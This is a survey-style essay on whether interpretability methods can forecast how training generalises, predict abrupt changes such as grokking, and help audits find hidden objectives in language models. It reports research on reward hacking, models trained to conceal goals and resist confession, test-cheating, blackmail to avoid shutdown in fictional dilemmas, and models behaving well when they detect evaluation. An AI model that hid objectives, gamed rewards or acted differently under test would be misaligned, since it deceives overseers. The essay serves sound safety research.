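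After ordinary fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the shared directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The account predicts all of this, and the results with random directions make general damage an unlikely explanation. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. If ablation stopped it from learning any bad behaviour, there was nothing to generalise. The experiment therefore shows that these directions matter for learning from bad data, but not that they cause the behaviour to generalise. It also used only one model.

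Researchers can also *add* the direction for an unwanted trait during training. The model then shows the trait without having to learn it, so less of the trait should remain when they stop adding the direction. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive formality in training data and found that this method substantially reduced them. But so did an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and is removed afterwards. A prompt requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so a developer would want evidence that adding a direction works better before using it.

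### Forecasts for new datasets and models

Bhalla and colleagues also forecast the effects of training on Dolci, a public dataset of paired answers used to train a model to favour one answer in each pair. They used an SAE to find groups of features that were more common in the preferred answers, and predicted that these would become more common in the model's own answers. The forecast accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). For changes that applied only to certain kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58.

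Their analysis also suggested that Dolci would weaken Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall. This is a useful warning about a widely used dataset, but it may not have required an SAE. A language model reading the pairs might also have noticed that the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests.

Internal methods have a better chance to prove useful on data that looks harmless. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used datasets that can change a model's preference for an animal, a place or a politician even though the text seems unrelated to it. They averaged the original model's activations over each dataset, multiplied the average by a strength *α*, and added the result to the activations while the model answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

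| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

GPT-4o and a keyword search detected none of these biases in the data. The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good, but the one for Reagan was far too low and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. The researchers tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as their prediction, which a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't do.

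Some methods forecast which questions will bring out misbehaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation. Nadaf used the first training step to calculate how much the model's answers to each group of test questions would shift towards misalignment, and the correlation with the actual shift was 0.77 to 0.80. But this calculation was poor at identifying which datasets were dangerous. By this measure, ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than insecure code did.

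A warning partway through training would still be useful if it came before the behaviour changed. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, from four open-weight models. Every ten training steps, they measured how far each model had drifted along these directions. They calibrated a monitor on four datasets and tested it on three new ones. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A single "evil" vector like Runjin Chen's missed 3.7% but gave false alarms on 25.5%. Monitoring the training loss, the error that training is designed to reduce, missed 47%.

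These are good results on unfamiliar data, but the monitor rarely detected danger before the behaviour test did. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm earlier than the test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behaviour tests. Without recalibration, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

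The broadest test of forecasts made before training did not use model internals. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as sycophancy. They developed their forecaster on weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable models and on held-out datasets.

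Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROC scores from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.65. The researchers built a forecaster that scored 0.80. First, a language model investigated the dataset and wrote a report on its flaws. A second step used the report to rate how strongly the data encouraged the failure in question and how strongly it encouraged any failure. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with how often the failure had occurred in earlier training runs and how often the target model already showed it.

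An internal method should have to beat this forecaster, because beating an unaided language model is too easy. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 0.785, although its probabilities were less accurate. They could not run the method from *From Data to Behavior* on the proprietary models in their test, so they could not compare the two directly. Their forecaster is also limited in that it predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, and when they used it to filter training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

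### What Anthropic learned by training and testing

Developers can also learn how training generalises by trying many datasets and testing the results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI resisted temptation in very similar dilemmas. To their surprise, this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

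They then tried conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles.

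Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. So they expected documents about Claude's principles to help too, although these look nothing like the test. The documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

This successful prediction about generalisation came from a hypothesis about what a model learns from the data. The methods are also clearly useful in practice, since Anthropic has applied them to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. This is a better record of forecasting fine-tuning than persona vectors have. In research on model internals, the result that comes closest is the J-space prediction that training a model on what it would say if interrupted would change its behaviour when it wasn't interrupted.

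But trial and error hasn't produced a general theory either. Kutasov's team don't fully know why documents worked better than chats, and they acknowledge that such gaps limit how well they can predict what their methods will do in new settings. They hope interpretability will help fill them.

### What a decisive forecast would look like

A decisive test would best use datasets that look equally harmless to a reader but affect the model differently. The paired false facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used are a good starting point. Researchers could prepare 20 such pairs and publish a forecast of which dataset in each pair will cause more misalignment, along with the layer, direction and strength they used. Someone guessing at random would get 16 or more right about 0.6% of the time.

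Researchers should also make predictions for the same pairs with the forecaster from *Alignment Forecasting* and with the simple measure of how improbable the training answers are under the model. A separate team would then train the models, including some from a family not used to develop the internal method, and test them in open-ended conversations. If the internal method got 16 pairs right and the other two got about ten each, it would capture something about generalisation that they miss. If all three got 16 right, developers could make useful forecasts without the internal method.

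To support a claim about the mechanism, the researchers should also predict what will happen when they remove a direction during training. Suppose they fine-tune a model on insecure code and ablate the toxic persona direction throughout. If that direction causes training on insecure code to produce broader misalignment, the model should still learn to write insecure code but should not start recommending crimes. It should also learn an unrelated skill at the normal speed. Ablating a formality direction instead should not prevent emergent misalignment. If ablating the persona direction also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, the result would be as ambiguous as Nadaf's.

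## Can internal measures forecast abrupt changes during training?

Some abilities appear abruptly during training, after a long period without progress on tests. A developer who could predict such a change could pause training and examine the model first. The best-studied example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in small transformers in 2022. A network first memorises its training examples, getting them all right but doing badly on new ones. Much later, after further training with no visible improvement, it rather suddenly starts to get nearly all the new examples right.

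### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and had memorised these by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

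By then the network was doing addition by rotation. It placed each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and it represented the angle by its cosine and sine. It then added the angles of the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

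Finally, it scored each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

One circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

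Waves at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers deleted everything else from the scores, the loss fell by 70%. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues then computed two progress measures on copies of the network saved earlier in training. For restricted loss, they kept only the waves at the key frequencies in the output scores, plus a constant, and measured the loss. This loss is low if the rotation circuit can do the task alone. For excluded loss, they removed only those waves and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing the waves hardly affects a network that has memorised its answers, but it raises the loss of one that relies on the circuit.

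| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was building the circuit for about 8,000 epochs, but its test results stayed flat because the memorised answers still interfered on new pairs. Test accuracy jumped only after weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, had removed the memorised answers.

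Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which the researchers took from the finished network. Another run would probably use different frequencies, so nobody could have plotted these curves during training. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

A footnote in the paper describes a version of excluded loss that works without knowing which frequencies a particular network will choose. Researchers remove each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and use the highest excluded loss, which gives broadly similar curves. Someone watching a new run could then tell that a circuit was forming thousands of epochs before the test results changed. The method still requires knowing how networks do modular addition, so it could give this early warning only for a task whose solution is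 already known.

All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but they grokked at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate when a network will grok.

The warning can also be much shorter. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. In the four runs they checked, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, after a plateau of several thousand epochs.

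They found an earlier sign by changing the weight decay for 500 epochs at different points on the plateau, restoring it, and recording when the network generalised. Early on the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Further along, larger increases reliably made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

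The method is hard to use for forecasting, however, because a researcher has to train each altered copy of the network until it generalises to find out whether the pattern exists yet, and a single run required 3,310 copies. It works well for studying training, which is what Lin and Wang use it for. They also chose runs with a clear, late jump. Only 177 of 1,000 candidate runs on the odd-and-even task reached 95% test accuracy, so a forecaster would first have to predict whether a network would grok.

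### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Theory has done better on that question. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training with weight decay minimises:

prediction error + ½*α*‖*θ*‖²

Here ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and *α* is the strength of weight decay. After a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the first term by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, which increase the second term. If one circuit memorises the examples and another does the addition, training will favour the one that reaches the same confidence with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

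A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. A circuit that does the addition can handle new examples without larger weights. With only a handful of examples, the memorising circuit should have the smaller weight penalty. Its penalty rises with each example while the addition circuit's stays constant, so the two should be equal at some critical dataset size, provided there are enough possible examples. If memorising adds 0.03 units of penalty per example and the addition circuit has a fixed penalty of 60 units, the critical size is 2,000 examples. This size shouldn't depend on *α*, which scales both penalties by the same factor.

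This accounts for grokking if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. The network memorises first, and if the dataset is larger than the critical size, training gradually replaces the memorising circuit with the efficient one. To check the premise, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had generalised did not.

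They also predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first is "ungrokking". If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should lose its ability to generalise. The loss should be sharp around the critical size and shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Experiments confirmed this. As the subset shrank, final test accuracy dropped from very high to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Ungrokking also occurred on other tasks.

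Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but these networks saw no new data, which makes a decline more surprising. The last prediction is the riskiest because weight decay drives the whole process in this account, so a natural guess would be that more of it changes the outcome.

The other effect, "semi-grokking", is a late rise to middling accuracy. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. The theory allowed this but didn't require it, since the network might also have ended up with only one circuit. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, including one that reached 83%. They suspect that many of these would have generalised fully with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

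The theory is incomplete because it does not explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still lists predicting the delay from the task and architecture as an open question. Even so, ungrokking is one of the field's best risky predictions. It followed from the idea of two competing circuits alone and did not depend on the sines and cosines, although Nanda's work had shown that one of those circuits exists and grows slowly.

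### When induction heads form

Language models change abruptly early in training, when they form induction heads, which are attention heads that help complete repeated sequences. If a passage has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that this shift didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and that it developed in the same way on a different dataset. Published estimates of when it happens range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens into training.

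Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, explain much of this range with a simple rule. If a model reads *B* sequences of *C* tokens before each update to its weights, induction heads start to form after about

574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

updates. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The Pythia models, a family of open models often used to study training, read 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the change forward in updates but push it back in tokens.

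Aoyama and colleagues fitted the rule to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and found that a model's size made no difference. When fitted to 28 of the models, the rule usually accounted for 80–90% of the variation in the other seven. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts, but this overstates the rule's accuracy because both counts rise with the number of tokens per update. All the models above 350 million weights were Pythia models with the same batch and sequence length, so the rule has had little testing on large models with other settings.

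Unlike any progress measure, this rule can be used before training starts. But it relies only on two training settings and uses no measurements from inside the network. Interpretability's only contribution to the forecast was to define the event being forecast, by identifying what an induction head does and how to score it.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, controlling how often a word came up again and how reliably the same word followed it. Induction heads failed to form when either was too low, and reliability mattered more.

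*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1.4B, two measures of how activations change through the layers jumped together between updates 256 and 512. According to the rule, induction heads should form at about update 390 with Pythia's settings, so the jump may be another sign of the same event. But the jump was measured on saved checkpoints, not forecast.

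### The local learning coefficient

Unlike restricted loss, the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be estimated without already knowing the algorithm a network learns, so it might reveal changes in networks that nobody understands. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near their current values. Some nearby settings of the weights raise the loss by less than a small amount *ε*. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε*^*λ*, where *λ* is the LLC.

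If a network had a single weight *w* and its loss were *w*², the loss would stay below *ε* for any *w* between −√*ε* and √*ε*, so *λ* would be 1/2. If the loss were *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, *λ* would be 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to *λ*. A low LLC therefore means that many settings of the weights work equally well, and researchers treat it as a sign of a simpler solution. To estimate it in a real network, they move the weights randomly around their current values and measure the average rise in loss.

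The link to abrupt change comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. After *n* examples, a Bayesian learner approximately favours the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + *λ* log *n*

where *L* is the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. The learner favours the simple one until about 9,100 examples and then switches.

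This formula could in principle predict when a transition will happen, but a forecaster would need to know the loss and LLC of the second solution before the network had found it. Neural networks also learn by gradient descent, which is only hypothesised to favour the same solutions as Bayesian learning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) includes among its research questions how far the theory can predict when a network will grok.

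Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model in each. In the first stage (up to step 900), the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second (to step 6,500), it learned common short phrases. The two parts of the induction circuit formed in the third and fourth stages, which ended at steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth.

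The LLC thus picked out the formation of induction heads without being designed to detect them, which is a good result for a general measure. But the researchers located the plateaus on the completed curve, and a plateau is recognisable only after it has ended. The LLC also fell in the third stage, whereas it rises in the theory's standard transition. Hoogland and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

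They did see one earlier sign. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. Again, they knew which heads to examine because they had the finished model.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026), two members of the team, later used the theory to calculate how giving a token more influence in training would change how tightly the loss constrains each attention head. The calculation picked out tokens associated with the induction circuit, most of them in repeated sequences. They predicted that ignoring these tokens during training would delay or prevent the circuit and that giving them extra weight would speed it up. Both predictions held across 16 small models. They weren't very risky predictions, though, since training that doesn't reward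 a model for completing repeated sequences is unlikely to teach it to complete them.

The result of their second experiment was harder to guess. They trained models to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, on data that a model could also classify perfectly by checking whether the counts of opening and closing brackets matched. Strings such as "))((", which the researchers left out of training, show which rule a model learned. On average, the models rejected only 31% of these strings, because most of the models had learned to count.

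Wang and Murfet then designed additional training strings that both rules classify correctly. The first set consisted of correctly nested strings with two extra closing brackets at the end. They calculated that this set would raise the LLC of the nesting rule and so favour counting. The LLC rose, and all 100 retrained models learned to count. They expected the second set to raise the LLC of the counting rule and so favour nesting. More models did learn nesting, and average accuracy on the omitted strings rose to 50%, but the LLC of the counting rule fell. Nesting gained only because its own LLC fell further. The models behaved as forecast, but the explanation behind the forecast was wrong, and the behaviour alone would not have revealed the error. Wang and Murfet suggest that they changed the data too much for a calculation designed for tiny changes.

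### Forecasts that need no mechanism

Some jumps come from the way people score a test. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 70% to 95%. If its errors are independent, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3% to 60%. Someone who recorded only complete answers would see an abrupt new ability, even though scoring each digit would have revealed the improvement much earlier. An internal measure should at least forecast jumps better than this kind of partial-credit score.

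Developers can also look for warnings in the loss curve, which takes little compute to monitor. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) looks for signs of later grokking in the curve's early oscillations. High learning rates can also increase oscillations without leading to grokking, so oscillations alone are not a reliable sign. Earlier training runs can also help developers forecast changes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes models that first follow the frequencies of single words and then rely more on longer sequences. A developer who has watched one run can therefore expect the same order in the next.

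*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses smaller models to forecast abilities that appear only in larger ones. Fine-tuning on a task, such as a set of school mathematics problems, makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and how much weaker depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. The paper fits a curve to this relationship and extrapolates to models that haven't been fine-tuned. This forecasts how capable a model must be to have the ability, which is often what a developer planning the next model wants to know. It doesn't forecast the training step at which the ability will appear.

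### A fair test on large models

The rotation circuit was found in a one-layer network, and the LLC's best results come from language models of about 3 million weights. In models with billions of weights, researchers have used the training settings to work out when induction heads form, and have detected abrupt changes after they happened. Nobody seems to have used an internal measure to predict an abrupt change in a model that large. Developers would most like warning of broader changes, such as planning that increases with model size, but these are even harder to define than induction heads.

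A fair test could start with an ability that appears suddenly in small models, such as carrying digits in long addition. Researchers would use those models to choose an internal measure and the level that would count as a warning of a jump, then apply both to 20 new training runs of models with a few billion weights each. Some runs should include too little arithmetic for the ability to appear, since otherwise a method that always forecasts a jump would look accurate. At regular intervals, the researchers would use only the checkpoints saved so far to forecast whether the jump would come within the next tenth of training, and publish the forecast.

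Others would forecast the same changes from partial-credit scores, the training settings, and each checkpoint's performance after a little fine-tuning on addition. Developers would have a reason to use the internal measure if it predicted the changes earlier than these did, with no more false alarms. If the partial-credit score worked just as well, they could use that instead.

The researchers could also test the mechanism by removing the half-formed circuit from some copies of the network during the plateau and predicting how long this would delay the jump. Removing a random part of the network of the same size should cause a much shorter delay. If both delays were the same, the jump probably didn't depend on the circuit they had been tracking.

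## Do internal methods find hidden objectives that other methods miss?

Before releasing a model, developers audit it for goals they didn't intend. Interpretability might help because two models can behave the same way for different reasons. One might put chocolate in a recipe because it learned from many chocolate recipes, and another because it learned that whoever scores its answers likes chocolate. The second would change its recipes if it learned that the scorer preferred something else.

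Researchers can measure how well an audit works only if they know what it should find. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to work out what it is. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

### The first game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate the chatbot's answers. The researchers gave their chatbot the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

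The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and abstracts about 52 fictional biases of reward models. According to these documents, an Oxford study had found that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate and mark down answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It began to exploit the other five as well, and sometimes exploited a new bias described in a news article in the prompt. Training in 47 separate habits would not explain this, so it is good evidence of a general objective. Finally, the researchers trained the model to resist questions designed to expose the objective.

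Four teams investigated the model. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | How they found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | SAE features and forced openings | 31 |
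| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Forced openings and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | They didn't | Over 70 |

Team 1's only member gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE features that became active. One of these features was also highly active on the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the sample of pretraining data. After reading a few of these documents, the researcher knew what to look for.

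Team 3 never used the model's weights. It used a forced opening, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The opening imitated a private note and broke off after "I should remember not to mention". Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the training data. The team was about to search for them when it happened to find the documents through a fictional name that recurred in the data.

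SAEs deserve less credit than the table suggests. Marks and colleagues had planned for one team with SAEs. On the first morning, a member in New York found the documents while most of the team was still asleep in California. The organisers then split the team in two. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, and the rest of that group took longer than the team without SAEs.

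Marks and colleagues also found that they could replace the SAE in Team 1's solution with semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. They searched the training data for texts similar to Team 1's sentence, using a small open-source model to measure similarity, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search didn't use the model under investigation, so Team 1's success doesn't show that the SAE revealed something hidden in the model.

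SAEs sometimes worked where semantic search failed. For example, a transcript in which the model added chocolate to a recipe could lead researchers to the relevant feature even though it didn't mention reward models. Two features for reward-model biases were also active on over 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even after ordinary questions. This suggests that the model's representation of its own role included the objective. But Marks and colleagues already knew the hidden objective, and they decided to examine that marker only after seeing such a feature there. They concluded that interpretability could in principle help with audits, but that they would need more blind games to know whether it does in practice.

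All three winning teams found the documents, which Team 4 could not access. The clearest lesson is therefore that access to training data helps, but even this is uncertain because there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background.

### Automated auditors

AI agents can replay an auditing game from scratch, whereas human auditors can play it only once because they then know the answer. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the original game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. This supports the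 suspicion that the SAE mostly helped to search the data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and invented citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained four models, two on documents describing the behaviour and two on conversations demonstrating it. Within each pair, one model received ordinary secrecy training and the other a stricter kind that also penalised confessions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

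The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool was black-box and raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Similar tools reached 51.6% by generating forced openings and 53.2% by simulating users' messages.

The internal tools included SAEs, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For models trained on documents with ordinary secrecy training, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. For models trained on conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference, and with the stricter secrecy training they did slightly worse than conversation alone. No tool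 helped much on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with strict secrecy training.

SAEs did help with one behaviour, a tendency to criticise regulation of AI. For one version of the model, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs, because features related to AI governance gave it a topic to ask about. But activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the black-box tools each led to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped to detect this, but when the model generated messages from imaginary users, many of the users claimed to work at Anthropic.

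These results depend partly on how well the agent used its tools. The same black-box techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts. Three of the five internal tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might never bring out a behaviour that depends on context. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might have made better use of the SAE.

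The ranking may also change as methods improve. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that isolates the largest component of the change fine-tuning made to a model's weights. This method substantially improved on earlier results for AuditBench models trained from documents. The paper also introduces a black-box alternative that compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of a reference model.

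### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an internal method that produces ordinary sentences. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives one activation vector *h*, without the text that produced it, and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor receives only this explanation and produces an estimate *ĥ* of *h*. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that make the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

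Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored this round trip by

1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An explanation can score well without being true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the explanations turned into gibberish, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

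The explanations still contain many made-up claims. One explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than details, and a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is "thinking" that way.

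Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave NLAs to an agent playing the original auditing game. They trained the NLA on general text, without the invented documents. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to work out that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models. Without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations linked this to known reward-model biases. Some explanations of the model's activations mentioned the Oxford study.

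This is the best evidence so far that an internal method can find an objective that other methods miss. A search of training data couldn't have produced this result, because neither the agent nor the NLA had the relevant documents. But the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, and several choices favoured the NLA. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules from Bricken's study to credit evidence from a model's internals. The old rules had undervalued such evidence, so the change was reasonable, but it makes a fair comparison harder.

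The NLA also improved the agent's success rate when the agent had all the training data. It gave no benefit when the agent had only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, because searching was enough. Agents did better with only the pretraining data than with the full set. They seemed to expect the cause to lie in the later stages of training, and they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it.

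Black-box methods could probably do more in this game too. In the original study, 11.4% of the model's continuations of text outside the chat format revealed important information about the biases. Sampling such continuations later came first in AuditBench, so any comparison meant to show that NLAs are needed should include it.

NLAs also don't explain a mechanism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box, and it might use an activation to infer things that the original model never computes. Its success in the game is a practical payoff, but it isn't evidence that anyone understands how the model pursues its objective.

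### When a model detects the test

Auditors of real models face a different problem, because these models may behave well only when they detect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%.

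The most obvious interpretation is that the 0% was misleading and the model would sometimes misbehave if it treated the situation as real, but the misbehavior could also be a side effect of steering. A direction for evaluation awareness may also represent caution or attention to rules, since caution is useful during a test. Subtracting it could make the model reckless in a way that it never is in ordinary use. Steering had side effects in AuditBench, where models steered towards "honesty" often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

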